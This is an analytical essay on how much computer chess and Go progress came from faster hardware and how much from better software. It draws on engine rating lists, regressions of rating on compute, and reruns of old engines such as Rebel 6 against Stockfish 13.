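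CCRL's hardware is less constant than this procedure suggests. The original benchmark used a single core, so an engine on four cores got roughly four times the processing in the same minutes. CCRL's founders counted the ability to use multiple cores as a merit of the engine. Most of the leading entries now use eight. CCRL also prefers versions of each engine compiled for newer processor instructions that handle many numbers at once. Neural networks benefit most from these instructions, but the benchmark runs Stockfish 10, which predates NNUE, so two machines that tie on it may run a modern engine at different speeds. Engines of the AlphaZero type run their networks on graphics cards, whose speed a processor benchmark does not measure.

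Game results determine only the differences between engines' ratings, so each list also needs a convention for its overall level. SSDF tied its level to the ratings of human players. In the forum thread *Rybka 2.32 on an Athlon 1.2 GHZ could not be that high*, one contributor guessed that the two scales agreed somewhere between 2700 and 2800, and that the computer list exaggerated differences away from that point. CCRL's ratings can be compared only within one pool, so they don't show how an engine would do against a human grandmaster. In September 2026, Stockfish 18 had 4093 points in CCRL's list for Fischer random chess, where the pieces start in shuffled positions, and 3829 in its list for another shuffled variant, Chess324.

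Rating lists compare engines from different periods through chains of opponents. If nobody matches engines more than 400 points apart, a gap of 1,500 points is measured through at least four links, and a small bias in each link adds up. The ratings could therefore exaggerate long-run progress even where the error margin for each engine is only ten points.

### Fifty points or one stone a year

Grace used all three lists and older estimates to measure improvement up to 2013, and found that chess programs had gained about 50 points a year over four decades. The steadiest evidence is the rating of SSDF's leading program at the end of each year, which rose by 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007. For the earlier period, Grace cites a 1994 article by L. Stephen Coles, who calculated a gain of about 40 points a year since 1960.

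Grace credits hardware with roughly half of this, while calling the estimates very noisy. The method is to estimate what faster machines should have added and subtract it from total progress. Grace's own figures allow a wide range of results. If computers doubled in speed every two years, the 77 points per doubling implied by Levy and Newborn's figures would mean that hardware supplied 38 of the 50 points a year. With the 0 to 30 points that Grace attributed to the doubled processor speed at SSDF in 2008, it would have supplied at most 15. Hardware's share could therefore be anything from nothing to three quarters. Half is a reasonable guess, but the data don't favor it over other values in that range.

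Grace found that Go programs improved by about one stone a year over three decades. A weaker player may start with extra stones on the board as a handicap, and each stone makes up for a difference of roughly one rank. Part of the evidence comes from the Ing Cup, a computer tournament that ran until 2000. Its winner could play strong youngsters, of about 6 dan on the European scale, for prizes that grew as the handicap shrank. The record handicap fell by a little under a stone a year, but very unevenly. It dropped from 17 stones to 13 in one year and didn't change for another three. The program Zen gained close to one dan a year on the KGS Go server between 2009 and 2013.

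Nobody recorded the hardware consistently. On KGS, programmers could use any computer they liked, and they tended to use better ones for important tournaments. Grace again concluded that hardware could account for about half of the progress, based on curves showing around 100 Elo points per doubling of computation. Crazy Stone gained 0.87 and 0.63 of a dan per doubling, and these figures can be used to check the estimate without converting between Elo and stones. If computation doubled every two years, hardware would have added between 0.3 and 0.45 of a dan a year, or a third to somewhat under half of the total yearly gain. The hardware share would be higher if Go programmers moved to clusters faster than ordinary computers improved.

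The archived copies of the lists, which Grace used for recent years, are noisy for a different reason. At the start of 2012, the top engines on CEGT's list all dropped by around 200 points at once. The older programs still played as well as before, so the testers had presumably changed their rating method. Graham Banks of CCRL gives the same explanation for some late jumps in CCRL's archived ratings.

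### The jump of 2008

The largest jump in these records that reflects real play came in 2008. That year SSDF switched its test machine from a single-core Athlon with 256 MB of memory to a four-core Q6600. People had criticised its old computers as substandard, according to ChessBase's *rybka fritz lead on the computer rating lists*. At the same time, Deep Rybka 3 took the lead from Rybka 2.3.1, and the top rating rose sharply. Based on SSDF's chart alone, either the new hardware or the new program could explain the whole jump.

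Grace attributes the average gain of 120 points to the new hardware. The gain varied by program; Fritz 11, for example, gained 166 points when it moved from the Athlon to the Q6600 in a version that could use several cores.

CCRL and CEGT did not change their hardware in 2008, yet they show a jump too. In June, before Rybka 3 appeared, CCRL (2008) ranked Rybka 2.3.2a first, 55 points ahead of Zappa Mexico II. By the following May, CCRL (2009) rated Rybka 3 at 3232 and Zappa Mexico II at 3070, a lead of 162 points. Zappa Mexico II was the same program in both lists, so the 107-point increase in the best engine's lead over it gives an estimate of the jump.

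The two figures give 120 points for hardware and 107 for software, so hardware accounts for a little over half of the gain. Using Fritz's 166 points instead raises hardware's share to 61%. SSDF also ran Deep Rybka 3 on the old Athlon, where it scored 3066. Rybka 2.3.1 had scored "well over 2900" on that machine, according to the forum thread, so the new program added at most about 150 points there. A software gain of 150 points would put hardware's share slightly below half. The estimates agree fairly well, given that they come from different pools with different time limits.

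AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* measured the same jump differently, by fitting a straight line to the ratings of SSDF's year-end leaders from 1984 to 2018 and looking for points where progress ran ahead of the line. The 2008 jump was the only one that stood out. It equalled four years of ordinary progress, or about 200 points at 50 points a year.

The even split in 2008 makes hardware look more important than it was over the whole period. The association had kept an old machine for years before upgrading, so the jump combines several years of faster hardware with only one new version of Rybka. The Athlon dates from 2000 and the Q6600 from 2007. Spread over those seven years, 120 points is only 17 a year, or about a third of the usual 50.

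Some of the 120 points also depended on both hardware and algorithms. Four cores help only if the program divides its search among them, and such programs are difficult to write. An engine from 2000 would have used only one of the cores.

### The lists since 2008

A current list is better for long comparisons than a series of archived ones, because the testers compute all its ratings together, by one method. The blitz list that CCRL (2026) published in May covers nearly two million games by 2,782 programs. Zappa Mexico II has a rating of 3009 on four cores. The leader of June 2008 was 55 points stronger than Zappa, so it would be at about 3064 on this scale. Houdini 6, a 2017 engine with a handmade evaluation, has 3520 on the same number of cores. That is a gain of 456 points in nine years, or about 50 a year. The leader in 2026 was Stockfish 17.1, at 3792 on eight cores. The gain over all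 18 years is 728 points, or about 40 a year.

These gains came without any increase in the reference machine's speed, apart from differences in cores and instructions, so they are mostly gains in software, measured on fairly modern hardware. In the four-way table of old and new programs and machines, the list compares the two programs in the new machine's column. This comparison puts programs written for much slower computers at a disadvantage, and the measured gains include everything the new programs do to exploit the faster machine.

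SSDF's list rose more slowly, even though SSDF upgraded its hardware again. Deep Fritz 11 was second in 2008 with 3085 points. In May 2023 Leela became the first engine to pass 3600, with a provisional 3610 after 297 games. Since the 2008 leader was rated above 3085, the top rating rose by less than 525 points in about 15 years, or under 35 a year.

Draws probably account for much of the slowdown. In March 2024, CCRL's blitz list rated five successive versions of Stockfish, from 14.1 to 16.1, between 3782 and 3804 (CCRL 2024). The newest was rated 10 points below the one before it. Two years later, Stockfish 17.1 was rated only 10 points higher than version 14.1 had been. Taken literally, these ratings imply that software progress almost stopped, although Stockfish's developers say that over roughly the same versions it became at least six times faster at the same quality of analysis.

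CCRL's ratings for Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting pieces, suggest how much draws in ordinary chess compress the gaps between engines. Torch v4 leads Wasp 7.00 by 205 points in ordinary blitz and by 372, nearly twice as much, in Fischer random chess. Draws may not explain the whole difference, because the core counts may also differ between the lists.

The rating method can add to the compression. CCRL uses a program called BayesElo, which assumes that equally strong engines draw equally often at every level. In 2023 CCRL still used a default setting from around 2006, which implies draws in about 27% of games between equals. When the real rate is much higher, a strong engine's many draws lead the program to rate its opponents too close to it. A higher setting would suit the top engines better, but no single setting can fit the whole pool. In May 2026 the engine Reckless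 had drawn 90% of its games, while engines rated near 2500 had drawn about a quarter of theirs.

Slower rating gains at the top of a list are therefore weak evidence that programmers are running out of ideas or that faster hardware is helping less, since the compression affects gains from both.

### A regression on computing power

Another approach is to measure how programs' strength has varied with the compute they actually used, instead of rating them on reference machines as the lists do. Thompson and colleagues did this for chess and Go, along with weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. They recorded a rating and a measure of compute for each program. They then fitted a straight line to the ratings against the logarithm of compute.

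| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the regression | 31 | 104 |
| Period of the compute data | 1957–2019 | from 1990 |
| Measure of compute | positions per second | floating-point operations per second |
| Elo per tenfold increase in compute | 242 (standard error 16) | 246 (standard error 24) |
| R² | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Growth in compute per year | 38% | 95% |
| Growth in rating per year | 37.6 | 84 |

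R² is the proportion of the variation in ratings that the fitted line accounts for. It would be 1 if every program lay exactly on the line and 0 if compute didn't help predict the rating. Thompson and colleagues take the chess figure to mean that computing power explains 88% of the variation in performance and that everything else, such as algorithmic improvement independent of compute, explains 12%.

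The slopes look sensible. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, so each doubling goes with about 73 points in chess and 74 in Go, close to the flat 70 that people often use. Before Deep Blue played Kasparov, its developers expected about 200 points from a tenfold increase in speed.

For chess, Thompson and colleagues took ratings from games between computers and humans up to 2006 and from the World Computer Chess Championship after that, when humans could no longer compete. For Go, they inferred a program's rank from its human opponents and the handicap stones, then converted the rank to Elo with the European Go Federation's scale.

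The measures of compute differ more seriously. Positions per second depends partly on the software. If a programmer rewrites the move generator so that it runs twice as fast on the same computer, the regression counts this as a doubling of compute and credits any gain in strength to hardware. Positions per second can also understate compute. By this measure, AlphaZero used nearly 900 times less compute than Stockfish in their match, but it did far more work on each position.

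The measure for Go, floating-point operations per second, describes the machine and so avoids this problem. But it covers only the compute used during play. Much of the strength of a program like AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught successor of AlphaGo, comes from training before its first rated game, and the regression leaves out that compute.

### Why R² is not hardware's share

Even with perfect measurements, R² would not show how much of the progress came from hardware. Suppose that faster machines add 10 points every year and better programs add 28, while compute grows by 38% a year, as it did in chess. In the roughly seven years compute takes to rise tenfold, ratings rise by 271 points, of which only 71 come from faster machines. A regression of rating on compute would have a slope of 271 points per tenfold increase and an R² of exactly 1. The calendar year would predict the ratings equally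 well. Reading R² as hardware's share would give 100%, when the true share is 26%.

This is what statisticians call omitted-variable bias. The estimated slope is

$$\hat\beta = \beta + \gamma\delta$$

where β is what a tenfold increase in compute adds to an unchanged program, δ is how much software typically improves while compute rises tenfold, and γ is the number of points that a unit of software improvement adds. In the example β is 71 and γδ is 200. Compute and software both improved over the decades in question, so γδ is almost certainly above zero for chess and Go as well. Nothing in the regression indicates how large it is.

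R² can also be low for reasons unrelated to software. The 104 Go programs include both hobby projects and DeepMind's work, and ranks estimated from a few handicap games are imprecise. This variety and imprecision scatter the points around the line, and the typical residual is 396 Elo points in Go, compared with 180 in chess. Better record-keeping would raise the R² for Go without changing what caused the progress.

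Thompson and colleagues ran their regressions a second time with the logarithm of the Elo rating in place of the rating. The R² fell from 0.88 to 0.80 for chess and rose from 0.49 to 0.63 for Go. Taking a logarithm can't change how much hardware contributed, so R² shouldn't be read as hardware's share of progress. The logarithm of an Elo rating also means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. Adding the same amount to every rating would change the R² of the second regression without changing any predicted game result.

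A better starting point is the slope multiplied by the growth in compute, which is how Thompson and colleagues define the contribution of computing in the theoretical part of their paper, before they turn to R². Chess compute grew by 0.14 a year on a base-10 logarithmic scale. At 242 points per tenfold increase in compute, that gives about 34 points a year, or 90% of the annual 37.6. In Go, compute grew by 0.29 a year, which they also round to 0.3, and the product is 71 to 74 of the annual 84 points. That share of 85% to 88% is almost 40 percentage points higher than the 49% obtained by reading R² as the contribution of compute. The Go percentage is only rough, because the rating trend begins in the 1970s and the compute data in 1990.

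The higher figure isn't hardware's share either, because the slope already contains software's contribution. In the invented example, slope times growth is 271 × 0.14, or all 38 points. This follows from the algebra. When all the regressions use the same programs, the calculated share is equal to

$$\frac{r_{EC}\, r_{CT}}{r_{ET}}$$

where each r is a correlation and E, C and T stand for rating, log compute and year. If rating and compute both climb steadily with time, all three correlations are near 1, and so is the share, whatever caused the climb.

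A more informative calculation keeps the measured growth in compute but takes the slope from a speed experiment or an engineering estimate, where the program stays the same. The Deep Blue team's 200 points per tenfold increase would give hardware 28 of the 37.6 points a year in chess, or 74%. At 50 points per doubling, hardware's share is 62%, and at 30 it is 37%. The highest share is twice the lowest, and the measure of compute still includes gains from faster code. But Grace's estimate of a half falls within this range, and all three shares are well below 88%.

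### Changes instead of levels

Two rising series will correlate even if neither affects the other, so in an appendix Thompson and colleagues compare changes in compute with changes in playing strength. They estimate, for example, how much stronger a program is than the one before it if it uses ten times the compute. This removes a steady trend, including steady progress in software.

The result for chess is much weaker. The slope falls from 242 points to 93, with a standard error of 55, and R² falls to 0.03. The 95% range for the slope runs from slightly below zero to about 200. Thompson and colleagues describe the relationship as statistically significant in every field, but the chess estimate misses the usual 5% threshold. The data are also hard to interpret, because the typical residual is 1,767 Elo points, while the whole upward trend from 1957 to 2019 is only about 2,300. With this much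 noise, the test can neither confirm the original slope nor rule out a much smaller one. Thompson and colleagues also note that the test is demanding, because programmers may need time to take advantage of new hardware.

The relationship holds up better in Go, with a slope of 209 points and a standard error of 37. This is good evidence that programs using more compute than their predecessors tended to be stronger, but it doesn't show that compute caused all of the difference, because large machines and new methods often arrived in the same project. In 2008 the MoGo team adopted Monte Carlo tree search and ran the program on a supercomputer. AlphaGo in 2016 combined neural networks with well over a thousand processors. Taking differences removes a smooth trend in software, but it cannot separate the effect of a breakthrough from the effect of the large machine it first ran on.

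### The case for a causal reading

Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim on experiments in each field, not on the regression. A weather service, for example, can run a forecast for two hours instead of one to see whether doubling the computing improves it, and such tests help to justify buying the next computer. The researchers also argue that owners would hardly have paid hundreds of millions of dollars for these systems if they didn't expect better results.

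The first argument is sound but limited. Matches between a fast and a slow copy of one engine are this kind of experiment, and they leave no doubt that compute makes programs stronger. But they do not establish the slope of 242 or the share of 88%. Anyone who relies on these experiments for causality should also use their estimates of the effect's size, which fall steeply as compute grows.

Spending is even weaker evidence of how much progress came from hardware and how much from algorithms. Someone who buys a supercomputer must think it worth the money, but they also pay programmers. In chess, the cost of the leading systems peaked with Deep Blue in 1996 and 1997 and then declined, while ratings kept rising. This doesn't prove that software became the main source of progress, because cheaper machines could still be faster, but it weakens the argument from spending for the later period. Thompson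 and colleagues concede that people may have been less careful to test the value of extra compute in chess after 1997.

They also state their conclusion more cautiously than the 88% figure, attributing at least half of the improvement to computing power "(and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it)". This counts software adapted to bigger computers, the third of Christiano's sources of progress, as part of hardware's contribution.

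The regression and CCRL's rating list differ widely on how much chess engines gained from software. If compute supplied 34 of chess's 37.6 points a year, as the regression estimates, everything else supplied fewer than 4, or about 33 points in nine years. On CCRL's reference machine, the best engines gained some 456 points in the nine years to Houdini 6, on the same number of cores and without a neural network. The list may exaggerate the gap, but that is unlikely to account for a more than tenfold difference. Much of the difference must come from programs that improved by making good use of better computers. The regression attributes those gains to compute because the two rose together, while the list attributes them to software because CCRL runs every engine on the newer machine.

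## Old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones

Rerunning the programs directly tests how well a modern engine would have played on an old computer and how far an old engine could get on a modern one. The rating lists and the regression show neither. The best-known series of reruns for chess is by hippke, partly in answer to Christiano's prize. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano planned to give at least $1,000 for any plausible version of the experiment and $10,000 for a clean and convincing one. When a commenter said hippke had already done half of it, Christiano suggested $1,000 for that work and listed what was missing: old engines on new hardware, published data, and tighter controls on memory and endgame tables.

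### Stockfish 8 on a 486

hippke had run the earlier tests in 2019 and described them in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020). They didn't involve an old computer. hippke limited the number of nodes that Stockfish 8 could search, and simulated 10,000 matches against slower copies of itself and a series of older engines. Published benchmarks then linked each limit to a processor speed in MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and each speed to a year.

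The newer program's rating fell from about 3400 on a 2019 machine to 2850, Kasparov's level, at 68 MIPS. A 100 MHz 486 from 1994 runs at 70 MIPS, so with better software an ordinary home computer could apparently have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue did. hippke estimated that the gap between old and new software was, at its widest, equivalent to a little over ten years of hardware progress, or two to three orders of magnitude in compute. The gap was smaller on the even slower 386, where no program can do much.

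hippke estimated an error of perhaps 20% in the compute figures, and certainly less than 50%. That looks optimistic. In speeds that hippke cited later, Stockfish 9 searches about 47 nodes per million instructions on a recent Ryzen processor but only 20 on a 150 MHz Pentium. Converting by MIPS therefore makes the old machine look more than twice as fast as it was. Correcting for this would replace the 486 with something like a 90 MHz Pentium, which still predates Deep Blue's victory.

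The comparison with Kasparov is less secure because it equates a rating among engines with a rating among people. When Stockfish's developers released version 11, they similarly estimated that on a modern four-core processor it could match the human champion at a classical time limit while using a thousandth of the champion's time. Four cores searching about 1.25 million nodes a second each would reach 5 million, and a thousandth of that is 5,000 nodes a second. The 486 would reach between 1,400 and 3,300, depending on the conversion. These two rough estimates agree to within a factor of four, which gives some support to hippke's result, but neither comes from games against a grandmaster.

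In *Old code (dedicated comp) vs New code (Stockfish) Tournament* (2021), Christian Petersen ran Stockfish 13 on something closer to a real old machine, an emulated Motorola processor slowed to about 45 MHz, where it searched some 300 nodes a second. It beat the Mephisto Amsterdam, a dedicated chess computer, 25–0. Against the much stronger Mephisto Genius 68030, it won 52 games, drew 4 and lost 3, for a rating lead of 375 points. The conditions weren't quite equal, since Stockfish often used 45 seconds or more per move while Genius had around 30. Another forum member also doubted that the emulator reproduced the old processor's timing accurately. Still, the result suggests that modern search techniques can work without modern speed.

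### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) compares two versions of Stockfish released eight years apart. A good processor costing under $1,000 ran Stockfish at 10 million nodes a second in 2013 and 78 million in 2021, so hardware improved about eightfold. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. A separate check at 10 million nodes per move gave a factor of 27, but it used only ten games.

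Stockfish 3 gained 189 points when given eight times its original compute. In tests between versions of Stockfish, the developers measured a gap of 631 points between Stockfish 3 and a later version. The gap was 379 points on CCRL's list, where both versions have played many other engines. The eightfold speedup therefore closes 30% or 50% of the gap, depending on the measurement, and hippke concluded that compute explains 30% to 50% of progress in computer chess.

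The self-tests give a figure two thirds higher than CCRL's, and this difference directly measures how much matches between versions of the same program can inflate the measured gain from a long series of improvements. The 32-fold result also supports the lower figure. Stockfish 3 gained 63 points per doubling of compute over its first three doublings. At that rate, 32 times the compute, or five doublings, would add 315 points. To make up 631 points, each doubling would have to add 126.

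The conclusion about hardware's share needs a correction, though. Both 379 and 631 are differences between the two programs on equal hardware, so they measure software progress alone. Total progress from the old program on the old machine to the new program on the new one also includes the 189 points from faster hardware:

| Measure of the software gap | Software | Hardware | Hardware's share of total |
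|---|---|---|---|
| CCRL's list | 379 | 189 | 33% |
| Stockfish's self-tests | 631 | 189 | 23% |
| Doublings of compute | 5 | 3 | 38% |

Software's share over these eight years was therefore about two thirds, not half. All three rows count hardware first, so software's share also includes the gain from the interaction between the two. Stockfish 13 also has NNUE, which Stockfish 3 lacked. hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less, so the result may differ in slower games.

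### Rebel 6 against Stockfish 13

To go back further, hippke needed a strong engine from the 1990s that still ran. Christiano and hippke had both favoured Fritz, but versions from before 2001 use a proprietary interface, and hippke found no converter. Another tester suggested Rebel 6. Rebel had won the 1992 world championship in Madrid, and its author, Ed Schröder, had adapted it to the modern interface.

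In the first attempt, Stockfish won all of about 1,000 games, which shows only that the gap is very large. hippke then rented a server and ran 18 games at a time, giving each engine one thread and 128 MB of memory. Neither engine used opening books or endgame tables, and neither could search during its opponent's turn. In 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, Rebel won none and drew 18, all with White.

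hippke put the gap at 941 points, give or take 63. The calculation is easy to check. Eighteen draws are worth 9 points out of 1,911, a score of 0.47%. By the Elo formula, the difference is

$$400 \log_{10}\frac{1902}{9} \approx 930.$$

hippke used two published ratings to divide the progress between hardware and software. SSDF's December 1996 list rated Rebel 6 at 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium, and a modern list rated Stockfish 13 at 3630 on hardware that hippke considered comparable to the rented server, a gap of 1,215 points. If Rebel is 941 points below Stockfish on the new machine, its rating there is 2689, which is 274 points higher than on the Pentium. By this calculation, hardware accounts for 23% of the progress and software for 77%.

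The hardware figure is the difference between two large, uncertain numbers. Chance could easily have produced anywhere from 11 to 28 draws instead of 18, which would put the gap at about 850 to 1,020 points and hardware's share at 16% to 30%. Even this range assumes that the games were independent, but without opening books, many of them may have followed similar paths.

Converting a score below half a percent into a rating gap also relies on the Elo formula in a range where there is little evidence that it holds. In the 2008 thread *Hardware vs Software*, Robert Hyatt, who wrote the engine Crafty, pointed out that a program that loses every game to opponents rated 2800 might be rated 2200 or 1000, and you can't tell which from the results. Don Dailey, who later wrote Komodo, used "bridge" players of intermediate strength for this reason. Another programmer compared the method to measuring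 a building one storey at a time. Bridge players would have given more decisive information than another thousand games between Rebel and Stockfish.

Joining the rating lists introduces a further error. *Computer chess progress over the last 20 years!*, by fierz, linked SSDF's and CCRL's ratings to estimate software progress, and the engine Rybka 1.2 had ratings only 7 points apart on the two lists. But a CCRL tester replied that CCRL had lowered its whole list by about 100 points, probably in 2012, and that a larger group of engines now stood roughly 100 points below their SSDF ratings. SSDF's own scale may have moved too. Its September 1997 list rated Rebel 8 at 2519, but the later list that fierz used apparently rated the same program on the same type of machine at 2412. The forum member who noticed this discrepancy suspected an error in fierz's adjustment instead. If both corrections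 apply to hippke's calculation, the total gap grows to 1,422 points and hardware's part to 481, or 34%.

The difference in thinking times is harder to correct for. hippke blamed diminishing returns for Rebel gaining only 274 points from a 200-fold increase in compute. But the stated limit, 40 moves in 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds a move, allows only 2.1 seconds per move, while SSDF's usual limit allows about three minutes. If the new processor was 200 times as fast but Rebel had only 1/86 of the time, it did little more than twice the work per move that it had done on the Pentium. At the server's measured 1.5 million nodes a second, Rebel would search about 3 million nodes per move, not the 17.5 million hippke gives. With equal thinking time, hardware's share would probably be higher than 23%.

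The figures above count the hardware gain first. Counting software first requires a rating for Stockfish 13 on the old machine, which hippke did not measure. The 2850 for Stockfish 8 on a 486 is a rough substitute. It is 435 points above Rebel's rating on the Pentium, or 36% of the total, and Petersen's 375-point lead over Genius is similar. Averaging 435 with the 941 points software gets when hardware is counted first gives software 688 points, or 57%. That may be somewhat low, because the substitute is an older Stockfish on a slower machine, but it summarizes these tests better than 77%.

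### How much compute the old program needs

At Christiano's request, hippke also looked for the point at which Rebel and Stockfish 13 were equally strong. Rebel needed 16 million nodes per move to match Stockfish with 20,000, a factor of 800. Both node counts are times converted at the speed of Stockfish on hippke's laptop. Rebel had 21 seconds per move and Stockfish had 0.026.

Christiano got a less impressive number from hippke's graphs by estimating what it would have taken to win the 1995 world championship, which Fritz won. The comparison used Stockfish 8, which predates NNUE, to exclude the compute spent training networks. With modern algorithms, a team could have won with about a fiftieth of Fritz's compute. With modern hardware, it could have won for far less than a thousandth of what the winner's computing cost. At that level of play, twenty years of software progress were therefore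 worth 5.6 doublings, or one every three and a half years, while hardware progress was worth at least ten. By this measure, Christiano judged software several times less important than hardware, even though investment in software had grown much faster.

The result is the opposite at the 2015 level of play, which old algorithms can barely reach with any amount of compute. If Rebel gained 50 points from every doubling, which is probably an overestimate at such high ratings, it would need almost 19 doublings to make up 941 points, and its 2.1 seconds per move would become eleven days. Christiano thought the 50-fold figure was more relevant to how fast AI might improve itself. If a chess project in 1995 had been given the next twenty years of ideas, it could have matched the leader with a fiftieth of the compute, but it would still have lacked the computers on which those ideas helped most.

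Roman Zhukov's *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move* (2020) tested a much larger time handicap between engines fifteen years apart. Zhukov gave Fruit 2.1, a leading engine of 2005, an average of 157 seconds per move, and gave a development version of Stockfish from April 2020, also without NNUE, about a seventh of a second. Stockfish still won 52 games, drew 37 and lost 11, a lead of 151 Elo points. It searched 187,000 nodes per move to Fruit's 275 million. Spread over three minutes, 187,000 nodes is about a thousand a second, not much above the 700 that Zhukov gives for the program Chess 4 on a mainframe in 1975.

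| Older engine | Newer engine | Years apart | Older engine's advantage in compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 3 | Stockfish 13 | 8 | 32 times | Level |
| Fruit 2.1 | Stockfish, April 2020 | 15 | About 1,100 times | Stockfish 151 points ahead |
| Fritz, 1995 | Stockfish 8 | About 20 | About 50 times | Level, on Christiano's estimate |
| Rebel 6 | Stockfish 13 | About 25 | 800 times | Level |

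The factor depends on the level of play, which was much higher in Zhukov's match than at the 1995 championship, so it doesn't rise steadily with the number of years. Dividing each factor by the number of years therefore doesn't give estimates of one underlying rate of progress.

### Why software's share grows with the time span

hippke proposed that the right answer depends on how far back one goes: compute explains about 50% of the progress over ten years, but only about 22% over 25. The reason is that an old program gains fewer points from each doubling as its speed increases, while new software keeps adding points.

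The rule of thumb that Laskos fitted to Houdini gives an idea of the size of this effect. If compute starts at a million nodes per move and doubles every two years, hardware adds about 400 points in the first ten years and about 260 in the next ten. If better software adds 50 points a year, it adds 500 in each decade, so its share of the total gain is 56% after ten years and 60% after twenty. Returns may diminish faster for older engines than for Houdini, but diminishing returns of the usual size wouldn't raise software's share from half to more than three quarters.

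Much of hippke's larger change comes from calculating hardware's share in two different ways. The 50% for the shorter period divides hardware's gain by the software gap alone, while the 23% for Rebel divides it by total progress. Using total progress for both, hardware's share falls from 33% over eight years to 23% over 25. With Stockfish's self-tests in place of CCRL's ratings, it is 23% for both periods. The mechanism is plausible, but these tests hardly measure it.

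### What a fair rerun has to control

Christiano and several commenters worried most about memory, because modern engines use large transposition tables. hippke used 1 GB in the 486 test, far more than such a machine would normally have had. In the later tests, hippke gave Stockfish 128 MB and called the effect of table size very small, only a few Elo. The larger losses that Stockfish's developers measured with a 1 MB table were on fast processors, which fill it quickly. A machine searching a few thousand nodes a second has much less to store. In Zhukov's match, Stockfish beat Fruit with a table of only 8 MB against Fruit's 256 MB, so memory for tables can't explain the result.

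A bigger concern is whether the program fits in memory at all. One commenter on Christiano's post said NNUE needs more memory than a 1997 PC had, and recommended Stockfish 11 for old hardware. A volunteer who posted in *Computer chess progress over say the last 20 years?* (2016) got Stockfish 6 running on a modem with 16 MB of memory, but gave up on Stockfish 7 after a few days. The modem searched about 4,200 nodes a second. It played 14 games against MChess, an old commercial program running at 300,000 nodes a second on a modern PC, and MChess scored only one and a half points.

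Processor design can bias a rerun in either direction. Old programs can't use the 64-bit arithmetic and extra cores of a modern machine, and new programs lose them on an old one. 64-bit arithmetic seems to make only a modest difference. In CCRL's list, the 64-bit version of Stockfish 2.2.2 was only 26 points stronger than the 32-bit version. Caches and vector instructions (which process several numbers at once) may matter more. A participant in *Computer Chess Progress*, a thread about a match between Stockfish 7 and the much older engine Ruffian, argued that Stockfish would slow down more than Ruffian on a processor with small caches and no vector instructions. If so, limiting both engines to short thinking times on a modern PC overstates how well the new one would do on an old machine. Engines that use NNUE would slow down especially on such a machine.

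Large neural networks are an extreme case. hippke found that Leela reaches a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium under tournament conditions, while Stockfish 8 needs only half as much compute for the same rating. Leela's disadvantage grew on slower machines, and some networks may not run on them at all. Leela gained slightly more from extra compute than conventional engines did. Rerunning a Leela-type engine at a 1995 level of compute would therefore show little of what made it an advance.

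hippke left out opening books and endgame tables, as Christiano had asked. The omission probably costs little. hippke thought books had little influence, and put the value of complete endgame tables for seven pieces at about 50 points, although they take up 140 terabytes. Letting an engine think on the opponent's time would have been worth about 30% more thinking time. None of this can make up a gap of 941 points.

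Engines search in rounds of increasing depth, and a fixed node limit may stop them in the middle of one. It also prevents them from saving nodes on easy moves to use on difficult ones. Participants in Zhukov's thread expected an engine to play better with the same average number of nodes per move if it could divide them up itself. For this reason, hippke's 486 test probably understates Stockfish's strength somewhat.

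The compute used to develop the engine is the hardest influence to remove. A critic in *Computer Chess Progress* said that Stockfish owes its strength mostly to fine tuning and massive testing in extremely fast games, which programmers of the 1990s could not have done. The results of those tests are in the code, so running Stockfish on a slow processor shows what a 1995 computer could have run without showing whether anyone could have developed it then.

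### Hyatt and the critics

Hyatt had argued for years that most of the progress came from hardware, and the 2008 thread began after Hyatt made this claim at a tournament. One critic replied that better pruning had cut the number of moves searched at each level from four to two, which makes a 20-ply search about a million times smaller. Uri Blass, another programmer, objected that this proves nothing, because a program that prunes more plays worse at a given depth. Blass preferred results from SSDF, where Rybka 3 on a single 1.2 GHz core had scored 20–19 against Deep Shredder 11 and 20–20 against Zappa Mexico II, both running on four cores at 2.4 GHz. Shredder and Zappa were both stronger than Fruit, the leader three years earlier, so Blass concluded that three years of software progress had been worth more than a tenfold gain in speed. Hyatt rejected the comparison because it involved different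 programs, and asked which techniques invented since 1995 could account for such progress.

Dailey sided with Hyatt at first and wrote that hardware's dominance was "not even arguable". Two years later, in the thread *harware [sic] vs software advances* (2010), Dailey argued that hardware and software had contributed about equally. They disagreed largely about how much faster computers had become since 1995. Hyatt's records showed Crafty searching 30,000 nodes a second on a 133 MHz Pentium in 1995 and an average of about 27 million on a recent eight-core machine, a factor of roughly 1,000 after rounding. Dailey started from published timings of an unchanged version of Rebel and got a factor of about 100 for one core of the fastest Intel processor then available.

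Most of the difference came from the number of cores. Hyatt estimated that Crafty had become about 167 times faster on a single core, but thought it absurd to measure hardware progress while ignoring five of a processor's six cores. Dailey replied that an engine needs good parallel code to use the extra cores, and that writing it is software work. Hyatt thought this work couldn't count as progress since 1995 because it had already been done by then. Hyatt had been running parallel chess programs since 1978 and had a better parallel search in 1989 than in 2010.

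Hyatt and Dailey also disagreed about whether it was fairer to run old programs on new machines or new programs on old ones. Hyatt argued that running an unmodified 1995 program on a 2010 machine hid much of the hardware gain, because the program couldn't use the new features. He therefore wanted to count changes made solely to exploit a new processor as hardware progress, and only ideas that work on any machine as software progress. Dailey thought this definition left out most of the work that programmers do. While rewriting Komodo, he had found a seemingly endless series of small improvements, each easy to forget, so he didn't think a speed test could treat the 1995 and 2010 versions of Crafty as the same program. He proposed taking a version from about halfway between the two dates, written for neither machine, and timing it on both. This would spread the disadvantage more evenly, but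 it wouldn't settle whether hardware or software should get credit for code that works well only on new machines.

Hyatt then played both versions of Crafty on the same hardware. The *Final results* put Crafty 23.4 360 points above version 10.18 from 1995, with each rating based on 30,000 games. These ratings are far more precise than anything in hippke's Rebel test, but they cover only one program, which Hyatt admitted was well behind the best by then. At a constant 70 points per doubling of speed, Hyatt's 1,000-fold gain in speed would add about 700 points, and software would account for 34% of the total improvement. With Dailey's factor of 100, software's share would be 44%. The field progressed faster than Crafty did, so both figures probably understate software's share for the best engines.

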